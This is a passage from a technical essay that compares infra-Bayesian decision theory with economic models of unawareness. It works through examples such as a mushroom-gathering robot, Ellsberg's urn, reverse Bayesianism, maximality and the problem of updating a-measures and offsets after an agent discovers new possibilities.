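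Worst-case reasoning doesn't reproduce the effect of the agent thinking of lawsuits, which raises the ticket's value to 50 cents in Grant and colleagues' model. The infra-Bayesian update changes beliefs only through observations. If an observation excludes no history, L is 1 everywhere, so the formula leaves each a-measure (λμ, b) unchanged and the ticket stays at 33 cents.

A defender can answer that thinking is a form of observing. Kosoy has proposed a setting called Turing reinforcement learning, in which an infra-Bayesian agent can also run programs on a computer. The agent is uncertain what a program will output, and the output is one more observation. When the investor works out how lawsuits bear on innovations, she would in effect be running a program and reading the result.

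This covers someone who knows which calculation to do and hasn't done it, but the investor hasn't thought of doing it. The agent's list contains every program, including the relevant one, but to learn from that program's output the agent needs a hypothesis that connects it to the firm. Without one, she can read the output and learn nothing about innovations, so what was missing from the state space is now missing from the hypothesis class.

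### A regularity that no hypothesis describes

Infra-Bayesianism was built for this case. Suppose a robot gathers mushrooms. Picking one earns 1 if it is edible and 0 if it isn't, while leaving it earns 0.5. The robot's only hypothesis is that each mushroom is edible with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. The worst-case expected reward for picking is 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so the robot leaves every mushroom.

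In fact, half of the mushrooms have a ring around the stem. These are edible with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.3. The camera records the rings, so the pattern is in the robot's state space. The robot's hypothesis is also true, because both probabilities lie in the permitted range. If the robot picked only ringed mushrooms, it would earn 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Instead it earns 0.5, and it has no regret when measured against what its hypothesis guarantees. The set allows for the pattern, but the robot can't use it, and no number of pictures will help because updating doesn't create hypotheses.

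One remedy is to include a hypothesis about rings from the start, along with hypotheses about many other features. A moderate number of these requires little extra data, since β in Appel and Kosoy's regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. But a yes-or-no feature sorts the 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures into two groups, and there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) ways to do this. With a hypothesis for each, the logarithm is about 9 × 10²⁹, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything within a realistic time.

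The designer therefore has to choose some features and leave out the rest. If someone later adds rings to the list, the robot undergoes something very like awareness growth, and the infra-Bayesian update has no step for it. Until rings are added, the credal set keeps the robot safe, a guarantee the Bayesian with the doubling blocks did not have.

### A new consequence

If a robot's goal really is the reward function in Appel and Kosoy's theory, the robot can't discover a new consequence, because every picture its camera could take already has a reward. A patient who discovers that a drug has a side effect differs from the robot because she cares about her health, which isn't a function of what she has seen so far.

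Kosoy made a similar criticism of the standard framework in the interview with Filan. In that framework, an agent can only value what it observes, whereas people care about someone's suffering even if they never see that person.

A robot tasked with keeping a family healthy could have a concept of illness that covers only infections and injuries. It gives its highest score to winter evenings when the family sits quietly and dozes with the heater on. After it acquires the concept of carbon monoxide poisoning, it gives the same evenings a score of zero. The utility of these histories has changed, while the histories and their probabilities have stayed the same. A lower expectation is computed for a fixed payoff function, so enlarging the credal set can't represent this change.

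A defender of worst-case reasoning could add the uncertainty about utility to the state. Each state would then be a history together with its true value, and the maximin rule would assume the worst value. But if the robot doesn't know which histories might conceal a harm, it must allow a value of zero for all of them, so every act has the same lower expectation. The robot can avoid this tie by suspecting only evenings with the heater on, but then someone has already partly thought of the danger. Karni and Vierø's "none of the above" consequence also avoids the tie, because it occurs only in states where something new turns up, but it is part of a model of awareness growth.

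### Goals that reach beyond the sensors

In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel published a more thorough answer, infra-Bayesian physicalism. It starts from a defect in hypotheses about sensor histories. When someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, the hypothesis "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is only slightly more complex than the robot's previous one, because "every pixel is black" is simple to describe in terms of the camera's pixels. To a physicist the hypothesis is absurd, since nothing in physics singles out that camera. A list of all histories may therefore be complete and still make the wrong hypotheses look simple.

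A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about a physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The bridge transform infers which programs the world is running by comparing what the world would be like if a program returned 0 with what it would be like if the program returned 1. If the two descriptions don't overlap, the world is certainly running the program. If they are the same, the agent can't be sure that the world is running it. Partial overlap gives an intermediate probability. The agent finds itself in the world by looking for its own source code. Its losses depend on which programs are running and what they return, so it can care about a person's suffering without observing it, if that suffering is a computation.

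Two features of this theory resemble awareness growth more closely than anything in the version with histories. First, each hypothesis has its own space of physical states, which may describe the world in terms of tennis balls, people, atoms or quantum fields. Second, the agent has a form of awareness of unawareness, because it always allows for a finer description in which further programs are running that the coarser one leaves out. In Kosoy's example, something beneath quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people.

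This approach requires a restriction called the monotonicity principle, which permits only loss functions under which running more programs never makes things worse. The agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, so if it wants the program not to run, the worst case is always that it does, and the wish can't affect any choice. As Filan pointed out, the agent can't want a happy person's program to run and an unhappy person's program not to. The household robot could aim for a computation that amounts to a healthy family, but not for the absence of one that amounts to a poisoned family. Kosoy called the principle the most controversial part of the framework and said that she and Appel didn't yet understand it well. Their article also proved no bounds on the agent's losses, although Kosoy expected simple ones when an agent can find out which world it is in with almost no loss.

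Physicalism is a partial reply to the problem of new consequences. It lets an agent have goals that aren't defined in terms of its observations, and it allows physical descriptions to become finer without limit. However, the list of programs is the same under every hypothesis, and someone has to specify in advance which of them matter. A designer who has never heard of carbon monoxide can't pick out the computation that corresponds to poisoning by it, and the theory has no rule for revising the loss function once someone learns of the gas.

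### A new act

If a robot's motors are fixed, every act is a sequence of commands that it could already give. The maximin formula takes the best of all policies, so an ideal agent has no acts to discover. But a real agent considers very few policies because there are so many. A robot that has two commands and receives one bit after each has 31 possible decision points over five steps, and so 2³¹ policies, about 2.1 billion. Over ten steps it has 2¹⁰²³. When the robot first thinks of opening a window to dry a wet floor, it has discovered an act, even though the commands were always available.

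Credal sets are unsuited to this problem because they represent uncertainty about what follows an act, and the robot never evaluated the act. Enlarging the set can lower the values of the acts the robot is considering, but it doesn't add the window as an option.

The case for imprecise hypotheses began with agents too small to compute the world, and such agents are also too small to go through their policies. A defender may say that finding a policy is a matter for search algorithms and that Bayesians have the same problem. That division of labour is fair for a theory of ideal agents, but less so for one motivated by agents' computational limits.

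If the robot is also given a new arm, the model has no set M(a) for the new commands. The natural default is to allow any result for a new command, but its lower expectation is then zero, so the robot won't try it while any familiar act guarantees more. It would experiment only if it also had hypotheses under which the arm was useful, but the old hypothesis class contains none.

Planning ahead can make an agent's early omissions persist, because the infra-Bayesian update keeps the agent to the plan it judged best at the start, and a small agent judges only the plans it has thought of. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* raises a related worry about AI systems that commit early to gain a strategic advantage over others. They might hastily adopt a way of following advance plans that mishandles awareness growth.

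### A small weight on "anything may happen"

Can the agent at least be cautious about what it has missed? Svetlova and van Elst quote the economist Mark Machina's advice for someone who expects the unexpected, which is to add a catch-all state with "a very ill-defined consequence". The infra-Bayesian version is the hypothesis that allows every distribution, under which an act's lower expectation is simply the lowest payoff it could bring. If this hypothesis has weight e, and the agent's other hypotheses together give the act a value of m, then the act is worth

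V = (1 − e)m + ef

where f is the act's lowest possible payoff, or floor.

Take a risky act with a mean of 0.65 and a floor of 0, and a safe act that pays 0.6 in every state. The risky act is worth 0.65(1 − e), while the safe act is worth 0.6 whatever e is. The agent switches to the safe act once e exceeds 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077. A modest suspicion that its model is incomplete is enough to make it give up a slightly better average. If the other act also has a mean of 0.6 but a lower floor, the agent needs more suspicion before it switches:

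| Floor of the other act | Weight on "anything may happen" at which the agent switches |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.7% |
| 0.3 | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 33.3% |
| 0 | never |

In the last row, the hypothesis gives both acts a value of zero, so it doesn't affect the decision. The agent then chooses the act with the higher mean, as it would if it had no doubts about its model.

An agent can rarely establish a minimum payoff for cases it hasn't conceived. A bank deposit pays the same in every state the depositor has thought of, but the bank may fail in a state she hasn't. If she counts the deposit as safe, worst-case reasoning makes her cautious about the risks she has thought of but leaves her exposed to the rest. If she accepts that nothing is safe in unconceived cases, the last row of the table describes her situation.

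The hypothesis can also stop affecting the agent's choice because of another situation the agent might face. Suppose the agent will soon be either in a town, where it can choose between the risky act and the safe one, or in a desert, where any act might yield nothing. Under the hypothesis that anything may happen, the worst case is the desert, so every plan has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then takes the risky act in the town even if it gives the hypothesis a weight of one half.

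The update rule leads to the same choice. When the agent arrives in the town, the rule multiplies the hypothesis's weight by zero, the smallest payoff the plan could have brought in the histories now ruled out. A narrower hypothesis avoids this. If it fixes the chance of reaching the town at one half and leaves everything else open, the threshold is again 7.7%. But the designer then has to know which parts of the world to leave open.

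### The meteor

In the comments on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, a reader raised a similar problem. An agent is playing a slot machine, and a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. The reader wanted an agent that could ignore the meteor, partly to avoid evaluating every possibility. They also noted that ignoring part of the world is optimistic if that part can only do harm, and pessimistic if it can only do good.

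The reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent already ignores a meteor that would kill it whatever it does, if the agent assigns 95% probability to the game behaving normally and 5% to "anything could happen, including the meteor". It would also ignore a meteor that brought everlasting bliss.

The reader objected that some acts, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value when a meteor is on its way. An agent that took the worst case would therefore spend much of its time on goodbyes. The reply agreed, but only for an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor is coming. Some invented payoffs show the difference:

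| Act | Normal game | Meteor | Worst of the two | 95% normal, 5% meteor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play all day | 0.650 | 0 | 0 | 0.6175 |
| say goodbye all day | 0.100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0960 |
| phone one's parents, then play | 0.649 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6176 |

Under full Knightian uncertainty, the agent considers only the meteor column and is as willing to give up the whole day as to make a short call. If it puts a weight of 5% on the meteor instead, it makes the call and then plays. The meteor then affects its choice only where a precaution requires giving up very little.

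This behaviour is sensible when someone has described the danger. The small weight is useful because the agent knows that phone calls are worth something when a meteor is coming. If nobody has thought of the danger, the agent's table has no column for it, and the agent can't work out which precautions to take from the distinction between a small weight and full uncertainty.

### Differences that choices can reveal

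Worst-case reasoning and unawareness also lead to different choices. At Ellsberg's urn, a maximin agent prefers the bet on red, with an expected value of $33.33, to the bet on black, whose expected value could be as low as zero. If the bet on black also pays $60 for a yellow ball, its expected value ranges from $40 to $66.67, and the agent switches to it. Raising the payoff on an ambiguous event therefore changes the agent's choice. But if the small print also promised a million dollars for a green ball, this would not change the choice of someone who had never thought of green balls and didn't read the small print.

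If an agent makes the same choice after a prize changes, that one choice is weak evidence of unawareness. A maximin agent that is aware of black balls still ignores a rise in the prize for drawing one from $100 to $1,000, because there may be no black balls. Schipper's test is stricter because it also varies what a bet pays if the event doesn't happen. Under this test, a maximin agent that considers every distribution possible counts as fully aware, because it prefers a sure dollar to a dollar paid only if the event doesn't happen.

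Awareness can also change choices when the evidence stays the same, as it does for the investor. Schipper (2025), in a preliminary note, describes a more abrupt change. His agent has several priors and acts on the one it trusts most. When it becomes aware of an event, it revises all of its priors and its confidence in them by reverse Bayesianism, then acts on whichever prior it now trusts most. If it was even slightly less than fully confident in its old prior, it may switch to another, and it then no longer looks like a reverse Bayesian to an observer.

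An infra-Bayesian agent can imitate such a change if someone's remark about the new event counts as an observation and one of the agent's hypotheses links such remarks to the old possibilities, but it will not make the change on its own.

A third difference concerns flexibility. In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied choices between menus like the traveller's. Suppose a diner will be in one of two moods. In the first, fish is worth 3 to her and steak 1. In the second, fish is worth 1 and steak 2. Kreps's formula adds up the value of the best available dish in each mood:

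V(menu) = sum over moods s of max over dishes b of U(b, s)

A restaurant with only fish is worth 4, one with only steak 3, and one with both 5. Kreps derived the formula from two axioms. The first is that adding dishes to a menu never makes it worse. The second is that if adding certain dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either.

The diner need not be able to describe her moods, so economists have used the formula to model unforeseen contingencies. However, a diner who knows both of her moods and is only uncertain which one will come makes the same choices, so the choices are not enough to infer that any contingency is unforeseen. Many different sets of moods also fit the same choices, a problem that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved in 2001 by letting menus contain lotteries.

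A maximin agent with a list of moods may value flexibility, as the traveller did when she packed both boots and sandals. But the catch-all hypothesis that anything may happen gives it no reason to. In the worst case the diner likes neither fish nor steak, so adding the second dish doesn't raise the menu's worst-case value. Someone who expects surprises often gives something up to keep options open, but the catch-all hypothesis supports doing so only for an option that guarantees some value whatever happens.

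### Certainty about the whole space

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows an event when the event has lower probability 1, meaning that every distribution in the agent's credal set gives it probability 1. Enlarging the set leaves the agent knowing fewer events. But the agent still knows the whole state space Ω in every state, even if the set contains all distributions, because every distribution gives Ω probability 1. This property is called necessitation, and when it holds, the impossibility theorem of Dekel and colleagues implies that no rule meeting the theorem's three conditions can describe the agent as unaware of anything.

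Physicalism uses measures whose total may be less than 1, so the lower probability of the whole space can fall below 1 and necessitation fails. But the agent then knows no event at all, because no event can have a higher lower probability than the whole space. This matches the second half of the theorem, which Svetlova and van Elst also report. If an agent knows everything implied by each event it knows, it can be unaware of something only if it knows nothing. The missing probability also doesn't make the agent cautious, because physicalist agents compare expected losses and missing probability adds no loss.

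Holliday would reject some of the theorem's conditions, as would Fritz and Lederman, so the argument doesn't rule out unawareness in an infra-Bayesian agent. But their approaches avoid the theorem's conclusion by recording which distinctions the agent can draw, and replacing one probability distribution with many doesn't record that.

### Other rules for choosing from a set

Part of the trouble with "anything may happen" comes from the maximin rule, and other rules use credal sets differently. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (January 2025), Anthony DiGiovanni favours the maximality rule, under which an agent prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If the acts rank differently under different distributions, the agent has no preference between them. DiGiovanni distinguishes his reason for imprecise beliefs from the infra-Bayesian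 one, because he isn't concerned only with environments more complex than the agent. He thinks conflicting evidence may give no reason to settle on any one way of weighing it.

*A note against the maximality rule*, a competition entry, considers an agent whose probability that a pause in AI development lowers the risk of catastrophe ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If someone offers the agent an even bet of one dollar that a pause lowers the risk, the expected gain lies between −10 and +30 cents. A maximin agent declines the bet, while an agent that requires all the probabilities in the range to agree has no preference. Raising the winnings to $1.10 changes the range of expected gains to between −5.5 and +36.5 cents, and the second agent still has no preference. DiGiovanni calls this insensitivity to mild sweetening. An indifferent agent would take the bet as soon as the terms improved.

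He also mentions minimax regret, under which the agent minimizes the largest amount by which another act could have turned out better. The table applies the three rules to the hypothesis that anything may happen, with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the last column, either act could have any payoff in this range in unconceived cases.

| Rule | Risky act (mean 0.65) or a sure 0.6 | Two acts without a floor (means 0.65 and 0.60) |
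|---|---|---|
| maximin | risky if e is below 7.7%, otherwise safe | higher mean, whatever e is |
| maximality | risky if e is below 7.7%, otherwise no preference | higher mean if e is below 4.8%, otherwise no preference |
| minimax regret | risky if e is below 33.3%, otherwise safe | higher mean, whatever e is |

The last column shows what the agent does when it has no refuge. Under maximin and minimax regret, the hypothesis has no effect, and the agent acts as though its model were complete. Under maximality, the hypothesis still matters. The difference in means is worth 0.05(1 − e) to the agent, but it could lose as much as e in the unconceived cases, and it suspends judgement once e is the larger amount. This seems a more honest response to unawareness, but it leaves the agent with no basis for choosing.

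DiGiovanni accepts this consequence. His later essay, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), applies imprecise values directly to futures that we can't conceive of. He concludes that we can't rank any strategy above another by its total effect on everyone's welfare, and he advises choosing on other grounds instead, such as a duty to address ongoing atrocities. A learning program with a single reward function has no other grounds, so it would have to choose arbitrarily among the acts the rule permits.

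Infra-Bayesianism also depends on the maximin rule for its results. Its regret bounds compare the learner with the highest lower expectation, and a rule that often leaves the agent without a preference doesn't determine a policy that such a bound could apply to. Kosoy's solution to Newcomb's problem, which assigns infinite reward to a wrong prediction, also needs the worst case. Under maximality, taking one box is infinitely better if the predictor expected two, and taking both is infinitely better if it expected one, so the agent has no preference between them. A reader of Diffractor and Vanessa suspected this dependence and asked whether the infinite reward would stop working under any rule other than the worst case. One reply was that some other rules reduce to the worst-case rule, and another was that infradistributions simply take the worst case.

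## Carrying sets of probabilities through a discovery

Infra-Bayesian agents hold sets of distributions but have no rule for adding states. Karni and Vierø's agents can add states, but they give every state a single probability both before and after a discovery. Economists have begun to combine sets of distributions with growing state spaces, starting with agents whose beliefs are precise until they discover something.

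### New states with uncertain shares

*Ambiguity under growing awareness* (Dominiak and Tserenjigmid, 2022) studies an agent that starts with one probability distribution and maximizes expected utility. After a discovery, the agent may hold a credal set and follow the maximin rule. Two conditions connect its choices before and after it. Unambiguity Consistency requires the old states to remain unambiguous, though the new ones may be ambiguous. Likelihood Consistency requires the old states to keep their relative likelihoods, as under reverse Bayesianism.

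Suppose an agent gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.4, then learns that the coin can also land on its edge or roll down a drain. It gives the two new results a total probability of 0.10 but has no idea how they share it. Tickets that pay a dollar then have these values:

| The ticket pays on | Probability | Value under the maximin rule |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.54 | 54 cents |
| tails | 0.36 | 36 cents |
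| edge | from 0 to 0.10 | 0 |
| drain | from 0 to 0.10 | 0 |
| edge or drain | 0.10 | 10 cents |

The edge and the drain resemble the black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid interpret ambiguity aversion here as a systematic preference for betting on old states over new ones. The agent would rather bet on an old state with probability 0.05 than on the edge, even though 0.05 is the middle of the edge's range.

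If the agent had discovered only the edge, there would be no ambiguity, because heads and tails have exact probabilities and the edge must get what remains. Unambiguity Consistency therefore lets the agent be unsure how the new states divide their total probability, but not how large that total is. This doesn't suit every discovery. Someone who has just learned that coins can land on their edge may have little idea how often it happens. Such a person might keep the old proportion, with heads one and a half times as probable as tails, but let the total for the new states range from 0.01 to 0.20. The probability of heads would then range from 0.48 to 0.594, making an old state ambiguous.

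In *Pessimism and optimism towards new discoveries*, Dominiak and Guerdjikova (2021) consider an agent that discovers finer descriptions of its old states. It has exact probabilities for those states but may be unable to divide them among the finer ones. For each state that has split, the agent's new beliefs combine a probability estimate with a degree of confidence in that estimate. The model also measures how optimistic or pessimistic the agent is about the ambiguity.

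Take an investor who gives an innovation a probability of 0.5 and then discovers lawsuits. A ticket pays $100 if the firm innovates and faces a lawsuit. She estimates that half of innovating firms face one, but puts a weight of only 0.6 on this estimate. In a simple formula of this type, the remaining 0.4 goes to the worst case if she is a pessimist and to the best case if she is an optimist:

- pessimist: 0.5 × (0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $0) = $15
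- optimist: 0.5 × (0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $100) = $35

With full confidence in her estimate, she would value the ticket at $25.

In both models a discovery creates ambiguity, whereas in Grant and colleagues' model it shrinks the credal set. Which result is more realistic depends on the agent's evidence. If past results already vary with a hidden factor, discovering it explains the variation. But an investor who has only just heard of lawsuits has no data to estimate their probability from.

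### Agents that start with a set

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid also extend their model to agents that follow the maximin rule from the start, and they call the resulting rule reverse full-Bayesianism. Full Bayesian updating usually means applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set separately. The reverse rule presumably requires that conditioning every new distribution on the old states gives back the old set.

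For example, an agent might give heads a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If it then gives the coin landing on its edge a probability of 0.10, its range for heads becomes 0.36 to 0.54. If the edge's probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20, the range for heads would be 0.32 to 0.594. In both cases, learning that the coin did not land on its edge would restore the range of 0.4 to 0.6.

A discovery that is evidence about the old states needs a looser rule. Piermont gives one for single distributions by generalizing extended Bayesianism to state spaces that gain new states. The new distribution must give the old states positive total probability. Conditioned on those states, it must be a distribution the agent could have reached by extending its old beliefs and updating on evidence. The old states are certain to keep their relative probabilities only if that evidence rules none of them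 out. We could apply this rule to each distribution in a credal set, so that the card player who discovers a second variant of the game could change his whole range of probabilities that his opponent is irrational.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized reverse Bayesianism to cover discoveries that eliminate old possibilities by making a previously possible state null. Such discoveries create an extra difficulty for agents with credal sets. Suppose a discovery eliminates tails, and one distribution in the set assigned tails probability 1. That distribution gave every remaining old possibility probability 0, so it has no proportions to preserve. The agent has to drop the distribution or find another way to extend it.

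### Extending an a-measure

Infra-Bayesian agents use a-measures, which are scaled distributions with offsets. No published work seems to extend a-measures to a larger state space. The rest of this section works out from the definitions what such an extension would need.

Splitting old states is the easy case. The agent can replace each distribution with all the finer distributions that agree with it about the old states. Every act the agent could describe before keeps its lower expectation, and nothing yet constrains how an old state's probability is divided among the new ones. The investor would still value a ticket on an innovation as she did before, but a ticket on an innovation with a lawsuit would be worth nothing to her until she had a hypothesis about lawsuits.

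The same openness is ruinous when the agent adds new states. Let μ be one of its old distributions, ν a distribution over the new histories, and q their total probability. The extended distribution is

(1 − q)μ + qν

If q can be anything up to 1, the set includes distributions that put everything on the worst new history, and every act falls to the lowest payoff it could have there. The agent therefore needs an upper limit on q. If an act had a lower expectation of m, and its lowest payoff f in the new histories is no higher than m, its new value is

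(1 − q_max)m + q_max f

This has the same form as the formula for an agent that gives a small weight to "anything may happen", and it has the same weakness when every act could yield nothing.

Neither theory of sets of probabilities provides a way to choose the limit on q, but Schipper's formula for the probability of a new species could. Suppose an agent has seen only heads and tails and allows any α from 0 to 0.5 and any θ from 0.5 to 2. After 10 flips, its probability of something new on the next flip ranges from 4.8% to 25%. After 1,000 flips, the range is 0.05% to 0.3%, so the agent would lower the value of a 60-cent ticket on heads by at most 0.2 cents.

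The agent also has to revise its scales, which record how probable each distribution made the observations so far. Suppose it has seen 100 ordinary flips when someone tells it about the edge. If a distribution gives the edge a 10% chance on every flip, the probability of seeing no edge landings in 100 flips is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With a 0.1% chance per flip, it is about 0.9. If the agent copied the old scale to both distributions, it would ignore this evidence. It should instead multiply each scale by the probability that the coin would never have landed on its edge, which it can do only if it remembers how many flips there were.

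### Offsets that go out of date

The offset is harder to repair because it is a single number, which doesn't show which branches or prizes contributed to it.

The agent in the earlier example did not know whether it was in COPY or REVERSE HEADS. It planned always to say "tails", and the coin landed heads. Its offset for COPY was 0.5, because there it would have won a prize worth 1 if the coin had landed tails. Suppose this prize was a bottle of tonic and all the others were cash. The agent now discovers that the tonic has a side effect that makes it worthless. The offset for COPY should therefore drop to 0, while the offset for REVERSE HEADS stays at 0.25.

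| Offsets | Reply on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stored | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| stored | "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| recomputed | "tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| recomputed | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent says "tails" with the stored offsets, but it should say "heads" with the correct ones. It can't work out the correction from 0.5, because that value would have been the same if the prize had been cash.

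The agent could avoid this by keeping its original distributions and its plan for every branch, then recomputing the offsets after each discovery. This would give up much of the convenience of a-measures, which let an agent forget the details of the past. Even full records would leave out part of the offset. If the coin could have landed on its edge on an earlier flip, the offset should include what the agent would have earned in that case, but the agent had no plan for it. This matters only if the missing amount differs between distributions, because it can then change which distribution is the worst and therefore what the agent does.

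Another problem arises when a new state has a lower probability of zero, as the edge does in the example with the drain. Suppose the agent has extended its set in this way and the coin then lands on its edge. Its plan would have earned 0.5 in every other case. Let x be the edge's probability, from 0 to 0.10, and v the payoff that the agent can now secure. Before renormalizing, the infra-Bayesian update gives this payoff the value

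min over x of { xv + (1 − x) × 0.5 }

The value is 0.5 when v is 0.5, and also when v is 1, because the minimum is then at x = 0. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0.5, even though it can see the coin standing on its edge. The distribution that gave the edge no chance now has a scale of zero, but its offset still limits the lower expectation. If x were at least 0.02, a payoff of 1 would be worth 0.51 and the agent would prefer it.

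*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) uses a related condition for a different problem. A principal offers a menu of contracts to someone whose type she doesn't know, and she may become aware of types she had never considered. This condition, called wariness, requires her to give at least some of the new types positive probability. The infra-Bayesian agent would need a stronger condition, under which every distribution in its set gives a newly discovered event at least some minimum probability.

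### Plans for events that nobody foresaw

Dynamic consistency requires an agent to stick to its earlier plan. If that plan covered only heads and tails and the coin lands on its edge, it is not obvious what this requirement means. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) proposes a weaker requirement for an agent that makes choices over many periods and expects to be surprised.

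The agent has a fixed list of actions. In each period, every action leads either to a known consequence or to "none of the above", and any new consequence discovered is added to the known ones. With two actions and one known consequence, there are 4 possible states in the first period. The next period has 4 again if neither action revealed a new consequence, 9 if one did and 16 if both did. There are therefore 38 possible histories after two periods and 618 after three, whereas a standard tree with four branches at every point would have 16 and 64.

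The agent knows the shape of this tree but can describe many branches only as ones in which something new happens. It can still make plans for them, such as accepting whatever new consequence an action produces. Vierø requires the agent's preferences to be consistent looking forward, for events it can already describe. For example, if the agent would now exchange a bet on such an event for a lottery with known odds, it must be willing to make the same exchange in the next period. She imposes no such requirement looking backward. After a discovery, the agent may change its plan, but it still regards the old one as right given what it was aware of at the time.

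This rule determines part of what the agent believes after a surprise. Suppose the agent expects that, if the first flip produces something new, the second will be heads with probability 0.54, tails with 0.36 and "none of the above" with 0.10. The coin then lands on its edge on the first flip. For the second flip, the agent must keep 0.54 and 0.36 and divide the remaining 0.10 between the edge and anything still unknown, but the rule doesn't determine how. If the agent didn't choose a division, it would have the same kind of credal set as in the example with the edge and the drain.

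To evaluate a plan, the agent uses a forecast of its own future preferences:

V(now) = sum over next states s of P(s) × { u(s) + βV̂(s) }

Here u(s) is the utility of what the plan yields in state s, β discounts the future, and V̂(s) is the forecast. Since the agent can't yet say how much it will like undiscovered things, the forecast gives all of them the same utility. Vierø also assumes that this utility never changes, so a bad surprise doesn't make the agent more afraid of the next one. She calls this perhaps the most controversial of her axioms.

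She applies the model to an investor who owns an asset, such as a business that makes plastic for water bottles. Someone may invent a new use for the plastic or find that it is toxic. Either discovery changes what the investor expects the asset to be worth later. This is usually true even if the business goes back to paying its usual dividend, because the investor now knows that the new dividend could recur. Asset prices are therefore more volatile than they would be if investors never discovered anything.

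Vierø's agent ignores branches that can no longer happen. It has a single probability distribution, so it needs no offsets, but an agent with a credal set would need them to keep to its plans. Vierø mentions that a discovery could make an agent averse to ambiguity, but says it is far from clear how that aversion would interact with awareness of unawareness or a long time horizon.

An infra-Bayesian agent could adopt a similar forward-looking rule. It would keep to its plan and its offsets until a discovery changed its state space, and then make a new plan. It could choose the new plan based on what still lies ahead, or choose the plan that would have been best from the start if it had been aware of the new possibility. The second option is close to a proposal by the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which an agent that follows advance plans responds to awareness growth by specifying a new prior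 over everything it can now conceive of.

Both options can expose the agent to exploitation. If an agent has never thought of the edge, a trader who has can sell it a ticket on heads for 60 cents. The trader then mentions the edge, the ticket's value to the agent drops to 54 cents, and the trader buys it back at that price for a certain profit of 6 cents. To avoid the loss, the agent would have to refuse any price below 60 cents, even though it now considers 54 cents fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows that when awareness grows, no rule can in general both lead the agent to the best plan from its new point of view and protect it from exploitation. The Center prefers that the agent choose the best plan, although this sometimes leaves it exploitable.

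An agent can partly protect itself by asking why someone has told it about a new possibility. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, the principal applies reverse Bayesianism only to types she can't rule out after the disclosure. Otherwise she might assign probability to types whose incentives don't fit what the other party has done.

### What each theory could take from the other

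For infra-Bayesianism, the main gain would be a way to continue after an observation that its model doesn't contain. The agent could extend its sets, revise its scales and offsets, and start a new phase of learning. Suppose discoveries divide T rounds into K phases. In each phase the agent has a true hypothesis, and its regret after t rounds is at most c√t for some constant c. Its total regret is then at most

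c√(KT)

apart from the rounds in which the discoveries occur, which cost at most 1 each if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is 1,000 for a single phase and about 3,160 for ten phases, or 0.003 per round. This holds even if the agent forgets everything after each discovery. Carrying the old sets forward would save it from learning the same facts again.

As with the robot that gathers mushrooms, the bound doesn't penalize the agent for a pattern it has yet to notice or require it to look for one. One model of unawareness, from a 2010 paper by Halpern, Rong and Saxena that Vierø summarizes, does address the search for something new. The agent is initially aware of only some of the states and actions in a decision problem. It has an "explore" action that may reveal others, and under certain conditions it can learn to act almost optimally in a reasonable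 time.

Infra-Bayesian regret bounds would give unawareness theory stronger results about what happens after a discovery. Most unawareness models stop at a single increase in awareness. Exceptions include a 2017 model by Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, in which beliefs are imprecise just after a discovery and converge to a single distribution over time. The regret bounds would also cover agents whose beliefs never become precise because the environment keeps changing in ways their hypotheses leave open.

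The infra-Bayesian update would also help the agent with the edge and the drain to keep to its plans. Contract A pays a dollar if the coin lands on its edge or rolls down the drain. Contract B pays 10 cents on heads and a dollar if the coin rolls down the drain. The agent then hears that the coin is not in the drain. Before renormalizing, the two contracts have these lower expectations:

| | Contract A | Contract B |
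|---|---|---|
| before the news | 10 cents | 5.4 cents |
| after updating each distribution separately | 0 | 5.4 cents |
| after the infra-Bayesian update | 10 cents | 5.4 cents |

If the agent updates each distribution separately, it wants to exchange A for B, because the edge may have had no chance. The infra-Bayesian update takes into account that in that case the drain was more probable, and A would have paid a dollar there, so the agent keeps A. If the agent later discovers that the seller would never have paid for a coin in the drain, the offset that supported this choice is wrong. The agent can correct the offset only if it recorded how the offset arose.
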